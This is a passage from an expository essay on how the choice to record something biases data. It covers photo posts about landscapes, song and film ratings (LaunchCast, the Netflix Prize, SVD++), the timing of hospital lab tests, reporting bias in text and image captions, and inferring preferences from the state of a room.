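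Van Zanten and colleagues say they assume that a landscape's value rises as more people post, photograph and share information about it. But their results also show how much access matters, since the number of posts fell sharply with distance from a city of more than 100,000 people. A modest hill near Munich can collect more photographs than a spectacular one in northern Finland because more people can get there easily. The statistical model includes population density and distance to cities, which corrects for some of this. Agreement between the three platforms doesn't rule out the remaining bias, because easy access would increase posts on all of them.

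The photographers are also unrepresentative. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (Krell, Bernd and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier analysis showing that YFCC is skewed toward the United States and, to a lesser degree, Europe. Tourist destinations are overrepresented, and some users contributed far more than others. Only about half of the items have a location, so the skew of the rest is harder to check. Within Europe, van Zanten and colleagues found that Flickr posts came largely from central and western countries, while Panoramio and Instagram posts were more widely spread. This is probably why the platforms gave different results for mountains in Slovakia, Romania, Bulgaria and Greece. On a map based on Flickr alone, these mountains would look less valued than the Alps partly because fewer people there use Flickr.

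Similar gaps appear within one country. *Next-generation visitation models using social media to estimate recreation on public lands* used on-site counters to record 286,343 visitor-days at 26 places in western Washington and 13 in northern New Mexico over the same 27 weeks in 2018. For every 1,000 visitor-days, Washington had about 39 days on which someone posted to Instagram, and New Mexico had about 30. One Washington site and six New Mexico sites had no social media posts at all, so a map of posts would show nothing there even though people had visited.

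Those figures are recording rates, like the ones for birds. If the number of photographs were exactly proportional to the number of visits, every place would have the same rate, and the photographs would add nothing to a visitor count. Most of the studies above treat differences in the rate as error in an estimate of attendance, but only those differences could show what visitors found worth photographing, as opposed to worth visiting.

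Even if a higher share of visitors photograph one place than another, that wouldn't show that it matters more to them. Tourists might photograph a remote lake because they don't expect to return, while people who swim in their local lake every week might leave their phones in the car. Researchers could test this by asking both groups how much they want their lake protected and comparing the answers with the share of each group that took a picture.

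## Films people rate and medical tests doctors order

People who share photographs rarely say how much they liked what they photographed, so it is hard to check what the choice to take a picture means. Film ratings and medical tests are easier to study because the record includes a score or a result as well as the choice to rate that film or to order that test at a particular time. Researchers can therefore measure how much the choice adds to the information in the score or result.

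### Songs people choose to rate

People usually rate films they chose to watch and songs they chose to hear. If most of the ratings are high, either people like most films and songs, or they mostly rate the ones they like. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) tried to find out which by studying users of LaunchCast, a Yahoo! internet radio service. LaunchCast used each listener's ratings to decide what to play next.

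In August and September 2006, 35,786 users took part in the study through its website. After a survey, each user rated ten songs picked at random from a set of 1,000, and could play a 30-second clip of each song first. The main analysis covers 5,400 people who had also rated at least ten songs while using the service normally, so it compares the same people's ratings of songs they chose and songs picked at random.

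The random songs received far fewer four- and five-star ratings. In about 1,700 cases, someone had rated the same song both in the study and in normal use, and the two ratings agreed well, so harsher rating in the study doesn't explain the difference.

Statisticians call data "missing at random" if, roughly, whether a value is missing doesn't depend on what the value would have been. Most methods for predicting ratings assumed the data were missing at random, but the LaunchCast ratings weren't. In the survey, 65% of users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it.

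The random songs also provide a baseline, as complete checklists do for birds. Marlin and colleagues used ratings of the random songs to estimate how common each opinion was, then calculated how often people rated songs they held each opinion of in normal use. The table compares these recording rates with the survey answers, matching the survey's five opinions to ratings of one to five stars.

| Opinion of the song | Users who said they rate such songs "very often" when they hear them | Estimated chance of having rated such a song |
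|---|---|---|
| Hate (1 star) | 78% | 1.4% |
| Don't like (2 stars) | 64% | 1.1% |
| Neutral (3 stars) | 37% | 2.7% |
| Like (4 stars) | 73% | 6.3% |
| Love (5 stars) | 94% | 22.5% |

People were about 16 times as likely to have rated a song they loved as one they hated. At the rates behind that ratio, someone who would love 100 of the songs and hate 500 would have rated about 22 of the songs they love and 7 of the songs they hate. Their ratings would suggest that they love three times as many songs as they hate, even though they hate five times as many as they love.

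Most users said they very often rate songs they hate, yet the estimated rate in the other column is only 1.4%. This is probably because the survey asked about songs people hear, whereas the estimate covers all the songs in the set. LaunchCast tried to play songs people would like, so users seldom heard songs they hated. The sleeping owls in the earlier example had the same effect.

Survey respondents also said they rated neutral songs less often than songs they loved or hated. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, point out that users could influence what LaunchCast played only by rating songs. Users therefore had a good reason to rate songs they felt strongly about, but little to gain from rating songs they didn't care about. The pattern could differ on a service that uses ratings for something else.

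### Predicting the missing ratings

Missing ratings can cause a system to make wrong predictions and keep its developers from noticing. Marlin and colleagues imagine a website where people only give five stars. YouTube was close to this around 2009, when about 90% of ratings were the maximum. A system trained on the imagined website's ratings would predict five stars for everything. If its developers tested it on other ratings from the same website, they would find no errors, even if people would have given one star to everything they hadn't rated.

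The LaunchCast study made a fairer test possible. Marlin and colleagues trained two models on about 218,000 ratings of songs that people had chosen to rate, then tested them on 50,000 ratings of randomly chosen songs. Both models sorted users into groups with similar tastes. One ignored missing ratings, while the other used the rates in the table's last column, so it treated a missing rating as evidence that the person probably didn't love the song.

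The model that ignored missing ratings was wrong by an average of 1.21 stars, and the one that used the rates was wrong by 0.71, about 41% less. This improvement depended on having random ratings to estimate the rates from. Marlin and colleagues had set aside 400 users for this, each of whom had rated ten random songs.

When the model had to learn the rates itself, with the estimates from those 400 users only as a guide, it improved much less. It inferred that nearly all the missing ratings would have been two stars. This is another identification problem, since a shortage of two-star ratings could mean that people rarely feel that way about a song or that they rarely rate the songs they feel that way about. A few thousand ratings of randomly chosen songs helped to distinguish between these explanations, which the much larger number of ordinary ratings had not done.

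In *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, Marlin and Zemel (2009) compared five models on randomly selected songs and on songs people had chosen to rate. The two models that accounted for people's choices about what to rate were the most accurate on the random songs, but the simple model that ignored those choices did better than either on the chosen songs. A developer who tested only on songs people had chosen to rate would therefore have picked a worse model for recommending unfamiliar songs.

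One of the two successful models also let the chance of a rating vary from song to song, because a service may promote some songs more than others. This model was slightly more accurate on the random songs. Both models assumed that people decide about each song separately, and neither used any information about the users or the music.

*Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024) reused the Yahoo! ratings but trained and tested models separately on each kind. Predictions were more accurate for the random songs, even though there were far fewer ratings to learn from. High ratings were rare for random songs, which may have made the ratings easier to guess, so the higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that each random rating is more informative.

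### Which films a person has rated

Knowing what people chose to rate can also improve predictions. In October 2006, Netflix, then an online film rental company, released about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. It offered a million dollars to the first team to predict ratings with at least 10% less error than its own system. The measure was root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors more weight. Netflix's system had an error of about 0.95 stars.

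The average customer had rated about 200 films, or just over 1% of the total. In *Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Collaborative Filtering*, Salakhutdinov, Mnih and Hinton (2007) noted that the list of films a customer had rated was useful even without the scores. If someone has rated "Rocky 5", they wrote, we already have a good idea of what kinds of film that person likes.

Their model was a neural network with hidden features that could be on or off for each customer. A feature might come to represent a liking for action films. In the basic version, each score a customer had given made some features more likely to be on and others less likely. The improved version also adjusted these likelihoods for each film the customer had rated, by the same amount whether the customer had given it one star or five. This change significantly reduced the error.

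Netflix told contestants which films the customers in the test had rated and withheld only the scores, an advantage that a real recommendation service would not have. Salakhutdinov and colleagues included these films in each customer's list. Most of the test ratings were more recent than the training ratings, so the model had information about some of the customers' later choices when it predicted how they would score those films.

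### How SVD++ uses the choice of films

In 2008 Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, published a model called SVD++ that lets us measure the benefit more precisely. *Advances in Collaborative Filtering*, by Koren and Bell, builds up the model in stages, starting with only averages. Suppose the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* scores 0.5 above average, and a critical customer named Joe tends to give 0.3 less than other people. The predicted rating for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

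The next stage adds personal taste. The model gives each film a list of numbers for its characteristics, such as how much action it has, and gives each customer a matching list of how much they like each one. It multiplies the two lists, number by number, and adds up the results. Nobody chooses the characteristics in advance. The model finds numbers that fit the known ratings, and some of the characteristics have no obvious meaning. This version is called SVD, after a related technique in mathematics.

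SVD++ adds another list of numbers for each film. These describe what having rated the film suggests about a customer's taste, whatever score they gave. The full equation is

predicted rating = μ + b(u) + b(i) + q(i) · [p(u) + Y(u) / √n]

where

- μ is the average rating, and b(u) and b(i) are the adjustments for customer u and film i
- q(i) describes the film's characteristics
- p(u) describes the customer's taste, as learned from their scores
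- Y(u) is the sum of the extra lists for all the films the customer has rated
- n is the number of those films

Dividing by the square root of n keeps the last term from becoming too large for people who have rated thousands of films.

Suppose the model uses only one characteristic, how much boxing a film contains. A customer has rated three boxing films, which each add 0.3 to Y(u), and a comedy, which adds nothing. Y(u) is 0.9, and dividing it by √4 gives 0.45. If the customer's scores suggest only a slight taste for boxing, with p(u) = 0.1, adding this to 0.45 gives 0.55. For another boxing film with q(i) = 0.8, the model adds 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44 stars to the prediction. Without the extra term, it would add only 0.08.

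The next table compares the errors of SVD and SVD++ on about 1.4 million ratings that were not used to train the models. The first column gives the number of characteristics.

| Characteristics | SVD (scores only) | SVD++ (scores and which films) | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9140 | 0.9131 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 0.9074 | 0.9032 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 0.9046 | 0.8952 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.9025 | 0.8924 | 1.1% |
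| 200 | 0.9009 | 0.8911 | 1.1% |

Once the model had the scores, also knowing which films people had rated reduced the error by about 1%, or 0.01 stars. The scores themselves reduced it about 16 times as much. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 1.054 stars, and SVD with 200 characteristics uses the scores to lower this by 0.153 stars.

Even so, using the choice of films helped more than making the model bigger. SVD++ with 50 characteristics was more accurate than SVD with 200. Koren and Bell also expect such information to be most useful for people who have given few ratings but left other records of their behavior, such as a rental history. The 1% is only the improvement from adding the choice of films to a system that already has the scores. Scores and choices partly reveal the same tastes, so the choices could help much more in a system that has nothing else.

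Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012) report in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* that all the leading contestants said such information had "made a vital difference". A 1% gain could be vital in this contest because the two best teams finished with the same error to four decimal places, and the winner was the team that had submitted its entry 20 minutes earlier.

Almost half of the customers had rated *Miss Congeniality*, the film with the most ratings, so you could probably infer little about someone's taste from the fact that they had rated it. Feuerverger and colleagues describe a way to account for popularity when comparing two films. If 20% of customers have rated one film and 10% have rated another, we would expect 2% to have rated both by chance. If 6% have rated both, the films probably appeal to similar people, whereas 0.5% would suggest that they probably appeal to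 different people.

The Netflix results also don't show how well SVD++ would predict ratings of films picked at random, because every film in the test was one the customer had chosen to rate. In the Yahoo! study, accuracy on songs that users had chosen to rate was a poor guide to accuracy on random ones.

### When doctors order tests

Hospital records also combine content and choice. The record of a blood test shows its result, but also that a doctor thought the test worth ordering, and when. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied all 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated over one year in 2005 and 2006, apart from those over 89 or of unknown age or sex. They looked at 272 common laboratory tests and checked whether each patient was alive three years after the end of that year.

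They first looked only at whether a patient had received each test, ignoring the results. Receiving the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), even after they adjusted for age, sex and race. For 211 of those tests, patients who had received the test were less likely to survive. For the other 22, they were more likely to survive. These 22 included cholesterol tests and others that doctors at these hospitals typically order during routine checkups.

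Agniel and colleagues then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival, which they could do for 210 tests. Timing consisted of the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 36 of the tests, neither the timing nor the result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of the other 174 (68%), timing predicted survival better than the result did.

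White blood cell counts are an example. An abnormal count can be a sign of infection or leukemia, and patients with abnormal counts were less likely to survive overall. But the time of the test could predict survival better than the result did.

| Comparison | Normal count | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal at 4 a.m., abnormal at 4 p.m. | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Normal on a Sunday, abnormal on a Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
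| Normal less than a day after the last test, abnormal at least a year after it | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. were less likely to survive than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a test at that hour suggests that someone was worried. Part of the difference arises because early-morning tests are more common among patients staying in the hospital, but Agniel and colleagues still found a link between the hour and survival after taking this into account.

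Much of the information in the timing came from the gap between tests. The gap was the best single predictor for 76 of the 210 tests, ahead of the result's value (56) and the hour (47). When the researchers used only one test per patient, they could analyze 248 kinds of test. The value was the best single predictor for 106 of these and the hour for 104.

Doctors still have reason to look at test results, since the best model for 127 of the 210 tests used both the result and the timing. The models were deliberately simple and left out patients' diagnoses and medications. A fuller medical history might already contain much of the information in the timing.

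### Recovering what doctors consider normal

Doctors' decisions can reveal judgments that nobody has written down. Doctors tend to repeat a test soon after a worrying result and to wait longer after a reassuring one. If long gaps usually follow results within a certain range, doctors as a group are treating that range as normal. In earlier work that Agniel and colleagues cite, Weber and Kohane used these gaps to estimate the normal range for 97 kinds of test.

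Agniel and colleagues suggest a similar use for insurance records, which may list a patient's tests without the results. A researcher could guess which results were abnormal by looking for tests that doctors quickly repeated. Agniel and colleagues also cite a finding that patients whose nurses recorded their vital signs more often were more likely to have a cardiac arrest. The nurses presumably checked more often on the patients who worried them.

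Sick patients therefore leave more records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Anesthesiologists grade patients' general health before an operation, with class 1 for healthy patients and class 4 for those with severe, life-threatening illness. Class 4 patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as class 1 patients. So a researcher who includes only patients with plenty of data will study an unusually sick group.

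### Taste and suspicion

People who choose to watch and rate a film usually like that kind of film. A doctor who orders a blood test at 4 a.m. believes something may be wrong, so the order isn't evidence that the doctor likes what the test might find.

Doctors also order medical tests for different reasons. A cholesterol test is often part of a checkup, whereas a doctor who orders a blood gas test is often worried about the patient's breathing. Someone who knew only how often doctors ordered each test couldn't tell which orders were routine and which were made out of concern.

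In both cases, researchers interpreted people's choices by comparing them with other data. SVD++ used star ratings to learn what rating a film indicated about a customer's tastes, so it could learn if people who rated one film tended to give similar films low scores. Agniel and colleagues used patients' survival to find out which test orders were bad signs. Most collections of photographs don't come with ratings or outcomes like these.

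Test orders contain some information about values, since a doctor who cared nothing for a patient would have little reason to order tests. But those values are hard to separate from the doctor's beliefs. Suppose a test costs $50 and a doctor considers it worth $1,000 to catch a certain disease. This doctor has reason to order the test whenever the chance of disease is above 5%. For a doctor who considers catching the disease worth only $500, the threshold is 10%. A doctor who orders more tests than another may care more about catching the disease or may think more of their patients have it.

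To tell these apart, an observer would need to know how likely each doctor thought the disease was. The patients' actual risk is a good substitute only if doctors judge it accurately. A doctor who greatly overestimates the risk of a rare disease will order many unnecessary tests and may look like someone who cares unusually strongly about that disease.

### When recording practices change

The meaning of a record depends on the practices that produced it, and these can change. Suppose 100 patients at a hospital have a blood test at 4 a.m., and 15 of them die within three years. If the hospital also moved routine tests for 900 healthier patients to 4 a.m., and 45 of them died within three years, the death rate for all 1,000 patients tested at that hour would be 6%. A model that still predicted 15% would predict two and a half times the actual risk, although nobody's health had changed.

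Agniel and colleagues warn that a model like theirs might only be useful at the two hospitals they studied, and that developers should update such models as practices change. They did not test their models at another hospital or in later years, but they cite evidence that recording practices change for reasons unrelated to patients' health. In one study, paying clinics to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses.

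Average Netflix ratings rose noticeably from around the start of 2004. Feuerverger and colleagues say that nobody knows why, but suggest that Netflix might have changed how it defined the ratings, introduced a recommendation system or attracted different customers. Koren and Bell reduced their model's error from 0.8911 to 0.8799 by allowing for changes over time in films' average ratings and in customers' habits and tastes. This reduction was slightly larger than the one they got from including data on which films people had rated.

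Using such predictions to make decisions can also change the practice they depend on. A long gap between blood tests predicts survival because it shows that doctors weren't worried, but as Agniel and colleagues note, a doctor would not delay a test to improve a patient's chance of survival. If a hospital rewarded long gaps, its records could look reassuring whether or not its patients were well. Similar problems arise when social media feeds use people's reactions to choose what to show them next.

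Developers can at least measure how much a model relies on the pattern of when doctors order tests. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses up to 39 blood measurements. Doctors often order these tests because they suspect a problem, and they test sicker patients more often, so the researchers separately measured how much the pattern of testing contributed to the predictions. A model that loses most of its accuracy without this pattern is likely to become unreliable if doctors change when they order tests.

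## What writers leave out because everyone knows it

Writers tend to write about things that are out of the ordinary. Reporting bias is the gap between how often things happen or are true and how often people mention them. Gordon and Van Durme illustrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) with counts from about a trillion words of web text. The word "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, compared with 725,034 for "breathed" and 610,040 for "hugged". The phrase "was late" appeared 368,922 times, and "was on time" 23,997 times.

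Software that takes such records at face value can reach strange conclusions. Gordon and Van Durme repeat a story from Douglas Lenat about Cyc, a large database of general knowledge whose development he led. Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in the database from that time were famous.

For crashes we also have a baseline, so we can work out something like a recording rate. The table divides the number of mentions of each kind of crash in the web text by the number of such crashes in the United States in 2006.

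| | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The rates are rough because the web text also covers other years and countries, but this is unlikely to explain an 18,000-fold difference between planes and cars. A later section describes a similar pattern in news coverage of deaths.

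How often people mention something is also a poor guide to how much they need it. In the same text, phrases such as "my arm" or "her arms" appeared about 26 times as often as the same phrases with "liver", although people can live without arms but not without a liver.

### Why people leave things out

Most researchers on reporting bias still explain it using the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that people in a conversation normally cooperate and expect each other to follow certain maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the conversation requires and no more. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. Others concern telling the truth and being clear.

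Stating the obvious can mislead people, because they assume the speaker had a reason to say it. In one of Grice's examples, someone asks how a friend is getting on in his new job at a bank, and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The second part is true of most bank employees, but saying it suggests that the friend or his colleagues are dishonest. People therefore have good reason to leave out this kind of fact even when it is true.

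Under the maxims, a writer may leave something out because the reader already knows it or because it doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. These reasons are quite different, and Gordon and Van Durme's examples include both. Nobody writes about "the man with two legs", because readers assume that a man has two legs. Few people have a scratch on their left arm at any given time, but nobody reports one, because it is trivial. The text omits both facts in the same way, so the omission alone doesn't show which reason applies.

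People leave things unsaid for other reasons too. Grice notes that a speaker may lack the evidence to say more, or may openly refuse to, as when someone says "my lips are sealed". People also sometimes avoid a subject because it is private, embarrassing or dangerous to discuss.

### Values nobody needs to state

If people leave out what everyone takes for granted, the values they share most strongly may be among those they state least often. Few restaurant reviewers write that food should be safe to eat. A system that measured how much people value something by counting how often they say so could rank quick service above safe food.

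This follows from Grice's account, but none of the counts above tests it directly, and there are some reasons to doubt it. Gordon and Van Durme suggest that people are more likely to report things they value, even when those things are unsurprising. Reports of a forest fire, for example, give the number of homes destroyed but rarely the number of chipmunks killed. People also state shared values to those who may not have learned them yet, so a children's book may say that hitting is wrong where a newspaper wouldn't. Laws and religious texts spell out many basic rules too. Training a model on many kinds of writing will therefore expose it to some values that most of that writing leaves unstated.

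A shared value is also easier to see when something violates it. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 hotel stays involve a noisy elevator, and 200 of those guests complain in a review. In 5 stays, the room has no bed, and all 5 guests complain. The reviews contain 40 times as many complaints about elevators, but guests who lacked a bed were ten times as likely to complain. This comparison requires knowing how often each problem occurred, which the reviews alone don't show. It also fails for harms that are hidden or whose victims don't write reviews.

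### The color of bananas

Researchers have used simple facts, such as the colors of objects, to test whether a model can learn what people leave unsaid. In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found that "green banana" was more than four times as common as "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitized books. They asked online workers how often each of 521 objects comes in each of 11 colors, then compared the answers with those of language models trained only on text. The models' answers correlated more closely with the word counts (about 0.63 on average) than with people's judgments (about 0.42). Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn.

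Results from larger models soon overturned that conclusion for colors. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, repeated the test with models of up to 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). For the 198 objects with one typical color, picking the color that most often appears before the object's name gives the right answer 44% of the time. After seeing five worked examples, the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM were right 82% and 81% of the time. Larger versions of PaLM gave answers that were more like people's and slightly less like the word counts.

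Liu and colleagues don't know how the larger models did this. The models may have memorized longer passages that describe typical colors, or learned that a sentence about "most bananas" differs from one about a particular banana. Either way, the text contained enough information to recover something people seldom state.

### What captions leave out

Captions are a harder test, because a model that learns from them has to connect words to what is in a picture. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined LAION, about two billion web images with captions supplied by people or websites. They searched the captions for words that express position, number, negation ("not") and time ("before" and "after"). Because a word like "under" can refer to a price ("under $25") instead of an object's position, they also checked samples of 100 captions by hand to see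 how often the words described the picture.

By their estimate, about 0.1% of the captions describe a spatial relation, 0.1% contain a relevant negation, 0.2% place the scene before or after something, and 1.7% count objects. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. The spatial estimate covers only "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of", so the share of captions that give any position is probably higher.

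Grice's maxims may explain why people rarely write down spatial relations or absences. Someone who writes "a cat left of a dog" implies that the cat's position matters, and leaves readers unsure whether "left" means the viewer's left or the dog's. Most people would just write "a cat and a dog", and hardly anyone would add that there are no parrots.

Kamath and colleagues then tested models on the four skills by having them choose the correct caption or number for each image. CLIP models learn to pick out each image's caption from among many, and the ones in the table learned only from LAION. The other models can also write text. All figures are percentages.

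| | Position | Negation | Number | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 11 | 50 |
| Small CLIP model (ViT-B/32) | 31 | 12 | 43 | 59 |
| Larger CLIP model (ViT-H/14) | 26 | 13 | 60 | 59 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 88 | 41 | 84 | 81 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95 | 42 | 92 | 84 |
| OpenAI o1 | 98 | 65 | 88 | 97 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The CLIP models did worse than chance on negation because they ignored the word "not". Given a picture of a red car, they tended to pick "a car that is not red".

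To see whether scale would help, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion images. Larger models trained on more data counted better, but the trend implied that they would need vastly more computation to match people. They barely improved on negation and didn't improve on position or time. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall either. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit this information, but one model is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

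The study's title is also stronger than its evidence. Among models that can write text, LLaVA-1.5 scored 38% on position with 7 billion parameters and 62% with 13 billion, so greater size did help there. Most of the proprietary models, which date from 2024, did well on everything except negation. Their developers haven't disclosed the training data, so their success doesn't show whether scale or deliberately collected captions made the difference.

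### Newer models and a rival explanation

Newer models have largely solved the simple position test. Kamath and colleagues took it from the What'sUp benchmark, which shows two household objects, one on, under, left of, or right of the other. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a model correctly answered 95.6% of yes-or-no questions about such photographs before the researchers trained it further. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model, is close to perfect at choosing among the same four relations.

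More complex scenes are still difficult. In *SpatialChain* (2026), Claude 4.6 was right on 93% of examples involving "in front of", but only 83% involving "right of" and 76% involving "left of". The researchers suggest that a model can often guess what is in front of what from the words alone, but must look at the picture to judge left and right.

Many models also still handle negation poorly. On a benchmark described in *HANCLIP* (2026), many modern models performed near chance on queries that depended on negation. Retraining a small CLIP model with a method designed for negation raised its combined score for matching images with captions containing negation by about 11%.

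What captions leave out may not be the main reason CLIP models fail, however. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (2026) tested whether giving such models the missing information would stop them confusing left and right. During training, the researchers paired captions with copies that swapped the two words, to teach the model to tell them apart. Accuracy stayed around 50%, within the range they had decided in advance to treat as no effect. They attribute the failure to the training method, which rarely forces a model to distinguish two words that appear in nearly identical contexts. Other researchers have had some success with similar captions, using different models and tests.

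Kamath and colleagues point out that when a caption does mention position, it usually names the main objects as well, and those are enough to match the caption to the right image. A CLIP model can therefore ignore the position even when someone has recorded it. Similarly, a model could fail to learn something about values from text either because people left it out or because training didn't require the model to use it.

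### Asking people to include it

If people leave something out only because they see no need to say it, they should be able to supply it when asked. Kamath and colleagues paid workers to write captions for the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets of instructions came from existing collections, and the fourth asked for position, number, negation and time. The table shows the percentage of captions that contained each of these, with one column for each set of instructions.

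| | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | All four requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

Negation rose from 2% under COCO's instructions to 52% under the new ones, and mentions of time rose from 2% to 44%. Part of the increase in mentions of time has a simpler explanation than reporting bias, because COCO's instructions told workers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. But mentions of time were just as rare under the LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions, which asked about position and number instead.

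Asking for longer captions was less effective. When workers had to write at least 50 words under COCO's instructions, the shares of captions that mentioned position and number each roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions used negation or mentioned time.

Kamath and colleagues couldn't afford to train a large model on captions written to their instructions. Instead, they trained LLaVA-1.5 further on existing data, with 39% of it involving counting, the same share as their instructions had produced. Its counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of training on ordinary data.

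Asking people to record facts they would otherwise omit recovers those facts, but it removes a choice that might have shown what mattered to them. A person who writes "there is no dog in the garden" without prompting probably expected a dog or wanted one. Someone who writes it because the instructions call for a negation may not care about dogs.

### What silence can show

A model could instead try to work out why people stayed silent. People do this all the time. In an example from eCampusOntario's *Chapter 8*, a textbook chapter on how people use language, Aya asks Bo whether Raj fed the cat and cleaned the litterbox. Bo answers that Raj fed the cat, and Aya infers that he didn't clean the litterbox.

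How much silence reveals depends on how likely the person was to speak under each explanation. In symbols,

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence | A) / P(silence | B)

where A and B are the two explanations, and P(silence | A) is the chance of silence if A is true. Suppose Aya thinks it equally likely that Raj did or didn't clean the litterbox. If he did, Bo would leave it out only 5% of the time, and if he didn't, Bo would certainly not say that he had. Bo's silence then makes it 20 times as likely that Raj didn't clean it as that he did.

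Now let A be that people take something for granted and B that they find it trivial. If 99% of writers would leave it out in either case, because nobody has asked them a question that would make them likely to mention it, the fraction is 1 and silence doesn't favor either explanation. If the two chances differ slightly, a model could still use a large collection of texts to tell A from B, but only if it knew roughly how often people mention things they take for granted and things they find trivial. Without that knowledge, more text doesn't help, which is the same identification problem as with the owls and crows.

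Knowing what the writer was trying to do also helps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), Grice's account concerns people who knowingly communicate to achieve a shared goal. Bo knows what Aya wants to find out, but someone who captions a photograph for a website may have little idea who will read it or why, so what they leave out is weaker evidence.

Writers also reveal their assumptions in what they do say, and Gordon and Van Durme list several ways to find them. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break, and "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people usually sleep at least daily. Gordon and Schubert had already used simple patterns in text to estimate how often people do ordinary things such as sleeping or eating a sandwich.

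The same approach could work for values. Someone who writes "at least nobody was hurt" after a fire implies that they consider injuries worse than damage to the building. How people arrange a room can also reveal their preferences. But remarks like the one about the fire have their own reporting bias. Gordon and Van Durme found far more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed".

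### Mentioning people who aren't there

To infer anything from what writers leave out, a model needs a good idea of what people would normally mention, and current models differ from people in at least one respect. *Bridging the Human-VLM Gap in Unwarranted Person Attribution Bias* (Madinei, Wen and Eckstein, 2026) compared human and model captions for 664 images with nobody in them. Both had to guess in one sentence what might be happening. People mentioned a person in 12.5% of their captions, compared with 48.8% for 22 open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each did so in more than half of theirs.

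The models mention people who aren't in the image most often when it contains things people use, such as tableware or tools. They write, for example, that "someone is preparing" a meal. This usually seems to be a guess about the scene rather than a misreading of the image. The guess can be reasonable, but most people would leave it out.

Madinei and colleagues don't settle on a cause. GPT-5 was further from human captions than GPT-4o, and GPT-6 Astra was further still, so the problem isn't going away on its own in newer models. One possibility they raise is that developers have trained newer models on more first-person images, where the person acting is mostly out of view. They don't propose reporting bias as a cause, and it isn't obvious why facts missing from captions would make models mention people too often.

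The models have some information about what people would leave out, even though they don't use it when writing. Madinei and colleagues asked eight models to choose between a human caption and a model's caption for the same image. The models penalized mentions of absent people even more strongly than human judges did. The researchers then used the models' judgments of pairs of captions as training data. This training reduced the share of captions mentioning an absent person from 46.4% to 10.4% in 14 other models that hadn't helped produce the data.

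## A robot that infers preferences from the state of a room

How people keep their homes shows some preferences they never write down. An unbroken vase in a lived-in room suggests that the residents have been walking around it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm that infers what someone cares about from a single look at a simulated room.

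They wanted to fix a problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Such a program is indifferent to anything the reward leaves out. In their main example, Alice wants a household robot to go to a purple door and rewards it only for being there. The shortest path runs over a vase, so the robot breaks it. Alice didn't think to mention the vase, because people rarely state preferences that their surroundings already satisfy.

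Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain how the room can fill this gap. If Alice had wanted the vase broken, she would have broken it already. If she didn't care, she would probably have knocked it over at some point. The intact vase suggests she has been careful. The carpet would look the same whatever Alice thought of carpets, so the robot can't learn from it whether she cares about them.

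### Working out what must have happened

The algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. The researchers give it a model of how the room works and a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. A candidate reward assigns a weight to each feature, and θ stands for all the weights together. The algorithm assumes that Alice has been acting for T steps, and then proceeds as follows:

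1. Start with some weights θ.
2. Work out how a person with those preferences would behave. The model assumes that people usually choose the best action, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones.
3. Add up the probabilities of all the pasts that end with the room as the robot found it.
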